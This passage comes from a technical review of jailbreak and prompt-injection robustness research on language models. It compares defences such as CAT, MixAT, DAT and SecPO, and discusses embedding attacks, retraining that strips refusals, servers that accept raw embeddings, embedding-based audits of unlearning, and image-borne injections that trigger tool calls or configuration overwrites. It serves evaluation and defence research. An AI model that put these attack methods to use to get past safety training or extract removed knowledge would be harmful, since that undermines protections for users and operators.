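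MixAT's lead over CAT on Zephyr holds in all these checks. Its worst-case attack success rate stayed between 12.5% and 17.5% over three runs, while CAT's never fell below 40%. On 240 HarmBench requests without GCG, the rate was 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT. The gap between defences is also large for prompt injection, where the most successful of Chen and colleagues' three adaptive attacks broke their text-trained model in 13.3% of cases and Meta SecAlign in 94%. Run-to-run variation doesn't explain gaps this large, although a new kind of attack could still change them.

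### What a worst-case rate adds

A worst-case rate prevents a defence from looking good just because it resists one popular attack. It also captures weaknesses spread across several attacks. If seven attacks each break a defence on 10% of requests, independently of one another, at least one succeeds on 52% of requests. The worst-case rate is about the same for a defence that one attack breaks half the time and the others never break. For CAT on Zephyr, no single attack in the table succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one succeeded on 70%.

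Adding attacks can raise the rate but never lower it, so it is comparable only between models tested with the same attacks. The judge's false positives also add up across attacks, as they do across samples in Best-of-N.

*MIXAT* gives MixAT's worst-case rate on Zephyr as 12.5% in the text but 15% in the main table, possibly because the two figures cover different sets of attacks. A rerun table that leaves out human jailbreaks also lists 12.5% for the first run. The 2.5-point difference amounts to one request, on which a human jailbreak may have succeeded when the other attacks failed.

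### Natural prompts that training misses

A new attack changed worst-case rates much more. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training can fail in two separate ways. The training set may contain too few of the prompts that people might naturally write to get a harmful answer, or the local search may be too weak to find the worst change near the prompts that the set does contain. CAT improves the local search but starts from a small, fixed list of requests, so it may not cover a request in the past tense or in another language.

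Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both by combining diffusion inpainting with embedding shifts:

1. For each of 100 HarmBench training behaviours, the diffusion model LLaDA 8B writes 1,000 prompts that fit a harmful answer.
2. The trainer sends them to the model under training before any updates, scores the replies with StrongREJECT, and keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour.
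3. Embedding-based training then proceeds as in CAT, with shifts around these 1,600 prompts.

A theorem supports using generated prompts in place of natural ones. Let the loss lie between −M and M, and let ε now stand for the average distance between the true distribution of prompts for a harmful answer and the diffusion model's. (The distance is total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts.) Then

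|risk on natural prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

Any two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the bound is useful only if ε is well below 1. Hu and colleagues don't estimate ε, and for distributions over whole texts it could be close to 1. They also keep only 16 of every 1,000 prompts, and the selected prompts no longer follow the distribution in the theorem.

A separate series of runs supports the idea more directly. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting attacks from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number, since training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour left the model more vulnerable, with a 61% attack success rate, than training on a single effective one.

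Hu and colleagues' main comparison used 100 requests from another test set, JailbreakBench, and scored the replies with the StrongREJECT judge. The direct attack sends each plain request 1,000 times and succeeds if any reply is harmful. Best-of-N also gets 1,000 draws, and inpainting uses 1,024 generated prompts. Success rates on Llama 3 8B are in percent.

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
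|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT, modified | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

Three of these rows separate the two causes of failure. Training on generated prompts without embedding shifts leaves inpainting at 23% but Best-of-N at 88%. CAT, which uses embedding shifts but not generated prompts, stops Best-of-N completely but leaves inpainting at 88%. DAT uses both and keeps both rates fairly low. This matches the DualAT experiment, where rewordings and embedding shifts also protected against different attacks. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because DAT and CAT on Llama 3 used different batch sizes, learning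 rates and weights on the usefulness loss.

The older defences also rank differently under Best-of-N. Circuit breakers have the lowest GCG success rate in the table, but Best-of-N breaks them on 56% of requests and never breaks CAT. Testing with GCG alone would not have shown this gap, because the GCG success rates for all the defences from earlier papers are within six points of one another.

### The attack that also wrote the training data

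DAT has the lowest worst-case rate by 41 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from the inpainting attack. Inpainting also produced DAT's training prompts. The test used different requests, but the same kind of generator produced its prompts, so the inpainting column favours DAT much as the GCG column favours R2D2.

Without inpainting, DAT's lead disappears. MixAT's highest rate under any remaining attack is 4%, and DAT's is 8%. The paper doesn't report a worst-case rate for the four remaining attacks combined, but it must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of all four, which is 4% to 10% for MixAT and 8% to 18% for DAT. MixAT is therefore probably a little better against these four attacks, although a difference of four requests out of 100 could be chance. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both have a highest rate of 5%.

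The inpainting result still counts against MixAT, because the prompts are fluent text that anyone could send and at least one of them worked on 77% of requests. The same MixAT model had a worst-case attack success rate of only 15% in its developers' tests, which used six other text attacks. An equally unusual attack might also raise the rate for DAT, whose comparison includes no PAP, TAP or human jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues open with the failure of earlier defences on past-tense and translated requests, but they don't report a separate test on either.

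Neither paper tests the finished models with embedding attacks, so their tables rank token-trained, embedding-trained and mixed defences only by their resistance to text attacks. Their ranking under a strong embedding attack is unknown.

### Why is CAT's rate 70% in one paper and 13% in another?

CAT on Llama 3 8B failed on 70% of requests under PAIR in *MIXAT* and on 13% in the test by Hu and colleagues. The defence, model and attack have the same names in both tests, but almost everything else differs.

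| | Result of 70% | Result of 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift in training | Small radius, as in the original recipe | No effective radius, 20 steps |
| Caps on the losses | Kept | Removed |
| Protection of usefulness | Imitates good answers to ordinary requests | Stays close to the original model's probabilities |
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| PAIR's effort | 20 parallel attempts of 3 steps | 1 attempt of 20 steps |
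| Attacking model | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 3 12B |
| Requests | 40 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Judge | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |

The first three rows show that these are two different defences. Hu and colleagues changed CAT because they found that the changes improved its balance of robustness and usefulness. The last four rows show that the models also faced different tests. PAIR could try up to 60 prompts per request in the first paper and 20 in the second, and Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge consistently gives higher rates than StrongREJECT. The precision of the weights probably doesn't explain the gap. On Zephyr, PAIR broke a CAT model on 55% of requests when both training and testing used 4-bit weights, and on 75% when neither did.

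Models that appear in both papers help to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the training recipe. Except for CAT, both papers used the same published weights for each model below. The figures are PAIR's success rates in percent.

| Llama 3 8B | 40 HarmBench requests | 100 JailbreakBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 67.5 | 30 |
| CAT, trained separately for each paper | 70 | 13 |
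| Latent training | 20 | 15 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5 | 3 |

The undefended model's rate fell by more than half, so the first test was much harder to withstand. The number of tries could explain this. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a 30% rate over 20 tries would become 66% over 60, close to the 67.5% in the table. The same calculation raises CAT's 13% to only 34%, about half of the 70% to be explained. This estimate is crude, because it also predicts 39% for latent training, where the first paper found 20%.

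The comparison with the undefended model suggests that the new recipe mattered too. CAT gave no protection against PAIR in the first paper, but in the second it cut PAIR's success rate from 30% to 13%. This moved CAT from last place to second, just ahead of latent training, while MixAT stayed first.

The ranking of attacks by success rate also varies between papers. Averaging over five replies, Fu and Wang found that PAIR succeeded against the CAT-trained Vicuna 7.8% of the time, less often than GCG. In most other tests of CAT, PAIR succeeded more often than GCG.

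Neither paper includes a test of both versions of PAIR on both versions of CAT with the same requests and the same judge. That test would show how much of the 57-point gap comes from the training.

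## Can a quick embedding attack predict resistance to text attacks?

Running several text attacks on every model takes a lot of computing power. A developer who wants to compare thirty models, or many checkpoints of one training run, may not have enough, whereas an embedding attack takes seconds. Its success rate may be far from the rate under text attacks, but it could still predict which models are more vulnerable to them if models that do badly under one kind of attack also tend to do badly under the other.

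### The cost of a full test

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, using 300 harmful requests and 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They tried to predict the worst-case success rate over six text attacks. The attacks supply 727 prompts for each request: 250 from GCG, 200 from AmpleGCG (a model trained to write GCG-like suffixes), 112 from human jailbreak templates, 100 from AutoDAN, 40 from BEAST and 25 from PAIR. Across all requests and models, that makes more than 7 million attempts.

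With 727 tries per request, judging errors add up, as they do in Best-of-N. Beyer and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both the HarmBench judge and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged it, which removes many false alarms but not cases where both judges wrongly flag the same answer.

They compared three quick predictors: an embedding attack, a prefilled answer (the model continues a reply that already begins by agreeing), and the plain request, sent once with no attack. The times are for one H100 GPU.

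| Test | Seconds per request | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Six text attacks | 1,731 | 144 hours |
| Embedding attack | about 5 | 25 minutes |
| Prefilled answer or plain request | about 1 | 5 minutes |

### Right order or right size

A predictor can rank models correctly while misjudging how much they differ, or the reverse. The following example uses four invented models, with success rates in percent.

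| Model | Plain request | Embedding attack | All text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 4 | 75 | 80 |
| D | 40 | 95 | 100 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For predictor values x and text rates y, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their rates. Plain requests put the four models in the right order, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.76 because three of the rates are bunched near zero. The embedding attack swaps models A and B, which lowers its Spearman correlation to 0.8, but its Pearson correlation is higher, at 0.90.

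The real results follow the same pattern. Across six model families, plain requests had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the text attacks. Beyer and colleagues report 0.90 and 0.79 for the other two predictors, the embedding attack and prefilling, without saying which is which. The 0.90 is presumably for the embedding attack, since they conclude that prefilling is generally the weakest predictor of the three.

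The paper also reports Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that a predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Plain requests scored 0.83 and the presumed embedding attack scored 0.73. Ignoring ties, a tester comparing two of these models would pick the more robust one about 92% of the time with plain requests and 87% with the embedding attack.

The paper's abstract names plain requests and embedding attacks together and gives a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94. These are easy to misread as two scores for one predictor. The 0.94 matches plain requests, whose linear correlation across families was low, so the 0.87 probably comes from the embedding attack. (The abstract of the workshop version by Beyer and colleagues gives 0.86 and 0.97.)

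Among variants of Llama 3 8B, plain requests again predicted the models' ranking at least as well as the other two predictors, but they had the lowest linear correlation (0.62) with the success rate of text attacks. The embedding attack is therefore better for estimating that rate, while plain requests are usually better for choosing between models.

### Why fewer than 50 requests favour the embedding attack

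The plain request ranked the models better than the embedding attack did, except on test sets of fewer than about 50 requests, where the embedding attack was better.

Except on very weak models, plain harmful requests generally succeed less than 5% of the time. Suppose two models answer 1% and 2% of them. With 50 requests, the first model has a 61% chance of showing no failures and the second a 36% chance, so the test will often fail to separate them or rank them in the wrong order. With 300 requests, the expected counts are three and six, which is rough but usable. If an embedding attack succeeds against the same models on 40% and 60% of requests, the expected counts are eight and twelve with only 20 requests.

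A tester could send about 250 plain requests in the time the embedding attack needs for 50. The embedding attack therefore has the advantage when requests, rather than computing time, are limited. Many of the published comparisons of defences use about 40 requests, few enough for the embedding attack to have the advantage.

Beyer and colleagues expect that testing with plain requests will require larger test sets as models improve. If a model answers one harmful request in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

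*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found a similar limit for a different quick predictor. The method converts a model's replies to a few test prompts into vectors and places the model near others that give similar replies. The vectors represent whole replies, and the method does not attack the model. Combining this method with the simple score from the same prompts cut the average prediction error by about 0.05 with five test prompts, but by only 0.003 with 50.

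### Sixty-five models and an unfamiliar attack

Che and colleagues also used their unlearning experiments to test whether an embedding attack can predict resistance to text attacks. They saved eight checkpoints from each of the eight training runs and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

Each attack had to use a single suffix or perturbation for all the questions, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The embedding attack shifted the vectors of a fixed introductory sentence within a limited radius, and the latent attack did the same to the activations at layer 5. These two attacks each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Among the text attacks, GCG took at least 5,120 forward passes, PAIR took 1,920 and BEAST took 630, so an embedding attack doesn't always take much less compute than a text attack.

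Four kinds of tampering rose and fell with the text attacks: embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning (deleting the 15% of weights that seem to matter least) and a short round of further training on harmless Wikipedia text. The correlations give more weight to models with a high unlearning score:

score = (drop in hazardous accuracy − drop in usefulness) / (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy by guessing)

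Circuit breakers, used here as an unlearning method, scored highest at 0.96. Gradient Difference scored only 0.17, so its results count for little.

All five text attacks were well known. For a harder test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a private attack that the other researchers could not see. Correlations with this attack's success were weaker, including the embedding attack's, and Che and colleagues name only pruning and harmless training as still clearly related to it.

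Text attacks already predict one another well, with success rates that correlated at 0.78 to 0.97 across the 65 models. Che and colleagues therefore tested whether tampering attacks improve predictions for a tester who already has some text results. They fitted a linear model on seven unlearning methods at a time and predicted the highest text-attack success rate for the remaining one. With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the share of variation explained from 0.77 to 0.82. Tampering attacks gave no consistent improvement in predicting the average text-attack success rate.

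The set of three predictors with the lowest error was BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack, though the fifth-best set was only about 4% worse. All five of the best sets included at least one tampering attack, which Che and colleagues take as support for mixing attack types. But half of the 12 available attacks were tampering attacks, so 91% of all possible sets of three include at least one.

The 65 models are also far from independent, because they share one base model and eight checkpoints of the same run tend to resemble one another. For this reason, Che and colleagues do not use their p-values for formal tests.

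Prediction was even worse across tasks. The analysis took each model's score on a second biology benchmark, from the UK institute, and removed the part that its ordinary accuracy on the first benchmark could explain. The remainder had little relation to tampering success on the first benchmark, except when the tampering was pruning or harmless training.

### In what sense is fine-tuning a conservative test?

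The strongest attacks retrained the model on a small amount of biology text, either adjusting all the weights or training a small add-on (LoRA). The better of the two did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the private attack on 60.

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on this work, Casper (2025) concluded that developers of closed models should try retraining them if they want a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, even though users can't change the weights.

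The evidence that the estimate is cautious is only empirical. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embedding vectors, so a search over all such vectors includes every text attack, but no similar argument applies to a few steps of retraining. For example, on Llama 3 before any unlearning, the best text attack raised accuracy to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%.

The estimate is also loose. For seven of the eight finished methods, the best tampering attack brought accuracy back to between 57% and 71%, while the best text attack reached only 27% to 39%. Guessing gives 25%. Although the bound holds for nearly every model, it doesn't help to choose between methods, because their rankings under the two kinds of attack disagree even without the two barely fluent models.

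The evidence is weaker for refusal. Che and colleagues found that retraining matched or beat the text attacks on eight of nine versions of Llama 3 8B, all but an uncensored one. Across these nine models, tampering showed no clear correlation with the five text attacks, but it did correlate clearly with Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation.

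*TamperBench* (2026), a later benchmark for tampering, describes evaluations in this field as fragmented, with papers using different attacks, threat models and metrics. That makes it hard to check the correlations by pooling published results.

### Ordering a few strong defences

Even with a correlation of 0.87, the typical prediction error is about half as large as it would be if the tester guessed the average for every model. This error hardly matters across a wide range of models, because an uncensored chatbot and a heavily defended one are so far apart. When the tester compares two strong defences, however, the error can be larger than the difference between them.

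Suppose a tester keeps only models with similar predictor scores, so that their spread is a fraction u of the original, and the scatter around the line stays the same. The correlation within that group becomes

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.87 and u = 0.2, it falls to 0.33.

Most of the models in *Fast Proxies* are ordinary chatbots. Of the 24 published models it lists, seven had special training against jailbreaks: R2D2, three CAT models, two with circuit breakers and one with latent training. Beyer and colleagues trained the other defended checkpoints themselves. The high correlations across families mainly show that quick tests can tell weak models from strong ones.

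The Llama 3 8B results that Hu and colleagues reported with DAT give a small test of whether plain requests predict the worst-case rate for stronger defences. Across seven models, including the undefended one, the rank correlation between success on repeated plain requests and the worst-case rate is 0.50. Across the six defended models alone, it is 0.19. Plain requests would rank DAT fourth, although it had the lowest worst-case rate. But DAT is only one or two requests in 100 behind the three models ahead of it, so the 0.19 is very uncertain.

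The embedding attack did better on the four defended models that Simko and colleagues compared. Its rank correlation with the REINFORCE text attack was 0.8 under either judge. But with only four models, a correlation that high would come up by chance one time in six. The correlation also depended on combining six settings of the embedding attack, which can give different results when used alone.

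Noise in the results of text attacks also limits how well any predictor can perform. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. PAIR's success rate against the same CAT weights varied widely between runs, so no predictor can reliably match a ranking of defences from a single run.

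### When training improves the predictor

An embedding attack predicts text results only if the same things make a model resist both. Embedding training can make the prediction unreliable, because CAT trains a model against the kind of attack that the tester would use as a predictor. Suppose small-radius embedding attacks and text attacks usually succeed at similar rates on ordinary models. If CAT cuts the embedding attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, a tester would expect text attacks to succeed about 10% of the time too. But their success rate falls only to the extent that CAT also protects against text attacks. In *MIXAT*'s test on Llama 3 8B, CAT gave no protection against PAIR.

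There is little published evidence on how common this is. *Fast Proxies* includes one run of CAPO training on Llama 3 8B, with four checkpoints, and all three predictors correlated strongly with the text attacks. But the success rates of embedding and text attacks both tend to fall during training, so they will correlate even if one falls much faster. The same applies to the paper's longer series of circuit-breaker checkpoints. Such a correlation helps a developer decide when to stop one training run, but it doesn't show that a CAPO model and a circuit-breaker model with the same embedding score are equally robust to text attacks.

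Prefilling the start of a model's answer can mislead in a similar way. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence meant for jailbreaks in the prompt, which its developers also tested with prefilling. The average success rate of prefilling across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 8B it remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Because the same training method changed this rate by very different amounts on different models, a rule that predicts resistance to prompt attacks from prefilling results on some models might fail on others.

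An embedding attack is a fairer predictor for defences that didn't train on embeddings. In the original circuit-breaker table, the embedding attack's success rate against R2D2 was much closer to PAIR's than GCG's was. Even that rather weak embedding search was a better guide than GCG to R2D2's resistance to an unfamiliar text attack.

To check whether embedding attacks predict resistance to text attacks in embedding-trained models, a tester could first fit a line relating the two attacks' success rates on models without such training. The tester could then see whether CAT and CAPO models fail under text attacks more often than the line predicts. Beyer and colleagues report a single correlation for each group of models, which can stay high even if every embedding-trained model in the group lies above the line.

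## When is an embedding attack the right test?

An embedding attack can be used as a substitute for text attacks, but it can also test a defence directly if a real attacker could carry it out. Whether an attacker could do so depends on who runs the model and what outsiders can send to it.

### Who can write the vectors?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model and give it any vectors as input. A malicious user can therefore carry out an embedding attack on an openly released model such as Llama 3. They can't do this through a text-only chat service, because the service itself turns the text into embeddings.

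In prompt injection, an attacker may have a model's weights but not direct access to its input. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on an open model. An attacker can download the same model and compute gradients on that copy, but can reach the company's assistant only by sending an email. The gradients help the attacker search for text to put in the email, but the attacker can't send the assistant embedding vectors.

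| Attacker | Can send vectors | Can compute gradients | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a downloaded model | Yes | Yes | Embedding attack and retraining |
| Uses a closed model through text | No | No | Text attack without gradients |
| Sends email to an assistant built on an open model | No | Yes, on a copy | Text attack, with or without gradients |
| Uses an open model on a server that accepts embeddings | Yes | Yes, on a copy | Embedding attack |
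| Sends images to a closed model | Only those the image encoder produces | No | Text in images, and altered pixels found on other models |

Kerckhoffs's principle, a common rule in computer security, is that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, apply it to language models and favour tests in which the attacker knows everything about the model. But an attacker who knows everything about a closed chatbot still can't send it embeddings. The principle therefore justifies testing the chatbot with gradient-guided text attacks such as GCG, but it justifies embedding attacks only if the developer also worries that someone will steal the weights and run them.

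### Servers that accept embeddings

Some serving software lets users send embeddings. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, accepts them if the operator enables an option at startup. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a user of the chat interface can then place embeddings in any message, before or after ordinary text. The simpler completion interface adds no chat template, so the user supplies the embeddings for the whole conversation, including the system prompt.

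The feature has spread to other products. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option for its NIM software, where it works only when NIM runs on vLLM. SGLang, another serving program, lists input embeddings as an alternative to text and token numbers. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* explains that the feature's ordinary purpose is to accept embeddings already produced by another system, such as an image encoder or a document search.

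vLLM's documentation tells operators to enable the option only for trusted users. The stated reason is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server, not that they may jailbreak the model. Crashes were not the only danger. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1. Malicious embeddings could corrupt the server's memory and possibly let the sender run code on it.

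If an operator lets the public send embedding vectors to a model with open weights, every user can run the embedding attack, because they can optimise the vectors on their own copies. With a private model, users could send vectors but would have no gradients, so they would have to search by trial and error. A developer deciding which tests to run therefore needs to check whether the server accepts vectors as well as who has the weights.

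### Attackers who could retrain the model instead

*Soft Prompt Threats*, by Schwinn and colleagues, is about attackers who have the model's weights. In their 2024 experiments, the embedding attack succeeded on every request to Vicuna, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, the two circuit-breaker models and the much larger Llama 3 70B. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of 20 answers was harmful.

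The attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while the text attacks in the comparison took about 3.5 to 37 minutes. The attack could run for up to 2,000 steps on the circuit-breaker models and 200 on the others, yet the times hardly differ, so the timing presumably stopped at the first success.

The attacker doesn't need a new search for each request. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tried it on the other half. The vectors worked on 91.6% of those other requests for Llama 2, 97.5% for Mistral with circuit breakers and 96.25% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers.

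Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues did this to Llama 2, using a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. After 50 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 88.8% of the unseen requests. The shared vectors reached that rate after nine steps and 91.6% after 20, with less memory and no examples of harmful text. The embedding attack had 20 chances per request, so this comparison may overstate its advantage if the retrained model had only one.

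Even so, retraining took little compute and was nearly as effective. An attacker could still retrain a model whose defence stopped every embedding attack, and in experiments by Che and colleagues, retraining was among the most effective ways to restore knowledge that a model was meant to have lost. Resistance to embedding attacks therefore makes an open model safer only if the model also resists retraining. The embedding attack is still a sensible first test, because if it succeeds within seconds, the developer can skip the slower retraining experiment.

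Control over the embeddings can also help an attacker who needs a text prompt. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens did not work, so Schwinn and colleagues used the embedding attack to get Llama 2 to write jailbreak prompts. It wrote 200 for each unseen request, and these succeeded on 43.6% of the requests. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write any. An uncensored model might have written equally good prompts, so the result doesn't show that embedding attacks are necessary for text jailbreaks.

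### Auditing a model that was meant to forget

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. Retraining from scratch without the data is expensive, so "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model until it no longer outputs the information. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may only have learned not to output it.

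An embedding attack can help to show whether information has been removed from a model or only hidden. Schwinn and colleagues optimised the vectors to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer, such as "Sure, the answer is". If the model then continues with the right answer, and guessing can't explain it, the information must still be in the weights. It doesn't matter that no ordinary user could send those vectors, because the claim under test is about what the model contains.

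The attack's target must not contain the answer. A single vector can make a model reproduce hundreds of tokens, so a search aimed at the answer itself could encode the answer in the vector. Auditing a model by retraining it on related text has a similar weakness, because the retraining may teach the model what the auditor wanted to find.

The main test used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, and the model's answers were graded by keyword search.

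| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Two earlier methods that read candidate answers from hidden layers | 7.2% and 9.0% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random answers per question | 27.8% |
| Embedding attack, a separate vector for each question | 25.5% |
| Embedding attack, one vector for all questions | 30.9% |
| Embedding attack combined with random answers | 38.2% |
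| Original model, asked once | 34.5% |

The attack raised the unlearned model's correct answers from two to 17, compared with 19 for the original model. But the attacked model got credit if any of its attempts contained the answer, while the original model had only one attempt. Asking the unlearned model 100 times without the attack recovered nearly as much, so an ordinary user could have recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information by repeating the questions. Some short answers are also easy to hit by chance over many attempts, and testing a model that was never trained on the books would show how many.

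Using one vector for all the questions worked better than fitting one to each, and adding more vectors reduced success. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both effects to overfitting, in which a freer search gets better at producing the opening but worse at drawing out the answer. A shared vector is also better evidence that the answers come from the model. One optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, which it can't have memorised.

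The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model can't have learned anywhere else. Schwinn and colleagues taught the facts to Llama 2 and then used two unlearning methods to remove 1% of them. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. Answers scored 0.28 and 0.26 with plain questions, and 0.49 to 0.54 with embedding attacks. Both sets of scores allow several attempts, which makes this comparison fairer than the Harry Potter one. However, word overlap can rise without the key fact being right, for instance if the attack makes the model answer in fuller sentences.

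A smaller experiment looked for text from a model's original training. Optimising vectors on 527 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book raised the overlap between Llama 3 8B's output and the true next sentence from 0.11 to 0.22 on 100 other pairs. Some of that increase could come from a better match to the book's style and vocabulary rather than from memory.

These results are from 2024 and apply to the unlearning methods of that time. Schwinn and colleagues note that two later papers from the same year supported the results: Łucki and colleagues showed that unlearning does not withstand attacks, and Wu and colleagues showed that the methods then in use did not reliably remove facts. A larger audit by Che and colleagues in 2025 reached a similar conclusion about unlearning hazardous biology knowledge.

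An audit that uses an embedding attack can prove only that information remains in the model. If the attack recovers nothing, the information may be gone or the search may have been too weak.

### Images as a way in

Many models also accept images or audio, which let an attacker supply any vectors that the model's encoder can produce. An attacker with access to gradients can often control the model this way. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used altered images to control all four systems they tested.

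An attacker without the weights has to optimise the pixels on other models and hope the image also works on the target. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompt injection. A user asks a harmless question about a scanned document, and the attacker wants the model to call a particular tool, such as one that sends a message, with exactly the right arguments. The table gives success rates in percent on 100 tasks. ARE, TransferEns and CoTTA optimise pixels on other models, while the attacks in the last two columns write readable text on the image.

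| Model | ARE | TransferEns | CoTTA | Plain instruction | Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |

The attack the paper is named after puts one line of text at the top of the image, instructing the model to begin its response with the exact output the attacker wants. A second language model then improves the wording over 50 rounds, with up to 32 candidates in each. The most successful attack therefore used the image, a continuous input, to carry text.

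ARE and TransferEns failed on every task, even with no limit on how far they could change the image. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests that they failed because a tool call has to match exactly, and a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L, whereas fooling an image classifier only requires moving it from one of a few labels to another. TransferEns also used three small models, with three or four billion parameters each, so images optimised on a model closer to the target might transfer better.

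Chen and colleagues used the same visible-text attack to test SecPO, their defence against prompt injection. They had trained Qwen3.6 27B only on injections in text, so the test showed whether the protection extended to instructions that arrive through the image encoder. The attacker tried to extract private information from the system prompt, to trigger a tool call, and to make an assistant called OpenClaw overwrite its configuration files. With up to 1,600 attempts per task, the attack never succeeded against SecPO. Its success rates were 80% to 100% against the undefended model and 77% to 100% against Meta SecAlign. The defended model still answered 95.2% of ordinary questions about the documents, compared with 96.0% before.

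The attack optimised only the wording, so the result is evidence about written instructions but not about continuous perturbations of the pixels. This matters because the model's weights are public, so an attacker could optimise an image on a downloaded copy and then email it to an assistant that runs the same model. Altered pixels are therefore a realistic form of prompt injection for open models that read images, even if outsiders cannot write embeddings directly.

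Some servers also accept ready-made media embeddings, so inputs aren't limited to what the encoder can produce. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* says operators must turn on a security option before the company's Dynamo software will process images, audio or video, and compares that option to one in vLLM for media embeddings.

### Worst case, sanity check or wrong test?

Researchers disagree about what an embedding attack shows about a model that attackers can reach only through text. Zou and colleagues, who developed circuit breakers, used embedding attacks as a proxy for the worst case, since text searches can miss jailbreaks that exist. On this view, a low success rate suggests that the defence is strong.

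Schwinn and Geisler, who broke circuit breakers with a better embedding attack, treat an unconstrained attack more as a sanity check, since it is too strong to represent users of a closed model. Such checks come from research on image classifiers, according to the 2025 position paper by Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues. An attacker with no limit on changes to a picture can replace it with a different one, so if a defence seems to survive, there is usually something wrong with the test.

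A low success rate is evidence for the defence when an embedding attack is used as a worst-case test, but a reason to suspect the attack when it is used as a sanity check. Zou and colleagues treated the low success rates of their original embedding attack as evidence for circuit breakers. If they had used the attack as a sanity check, the same rates would have given them reason to suspect it, and they would have been right. Testers can reasonably read a low rate as a worst-case result only after they have shown that the attack's search is strong.

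Chen and colleagues leave embedding attacks out of their tests of SecPO because attackers in their setting supply text. This reason holds for any assistant that reads only text, whoever has the weights. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the weights, and argue that gradient-guided text attacks produce gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can easily catch. These points are weaker, because Chen and colleagues have published the weights of their defended models, and the operator would have to add the filter. They did run GCG as an extra test, and it succeeded in 5.8% of cases against their defended Llama 3.1 8B.

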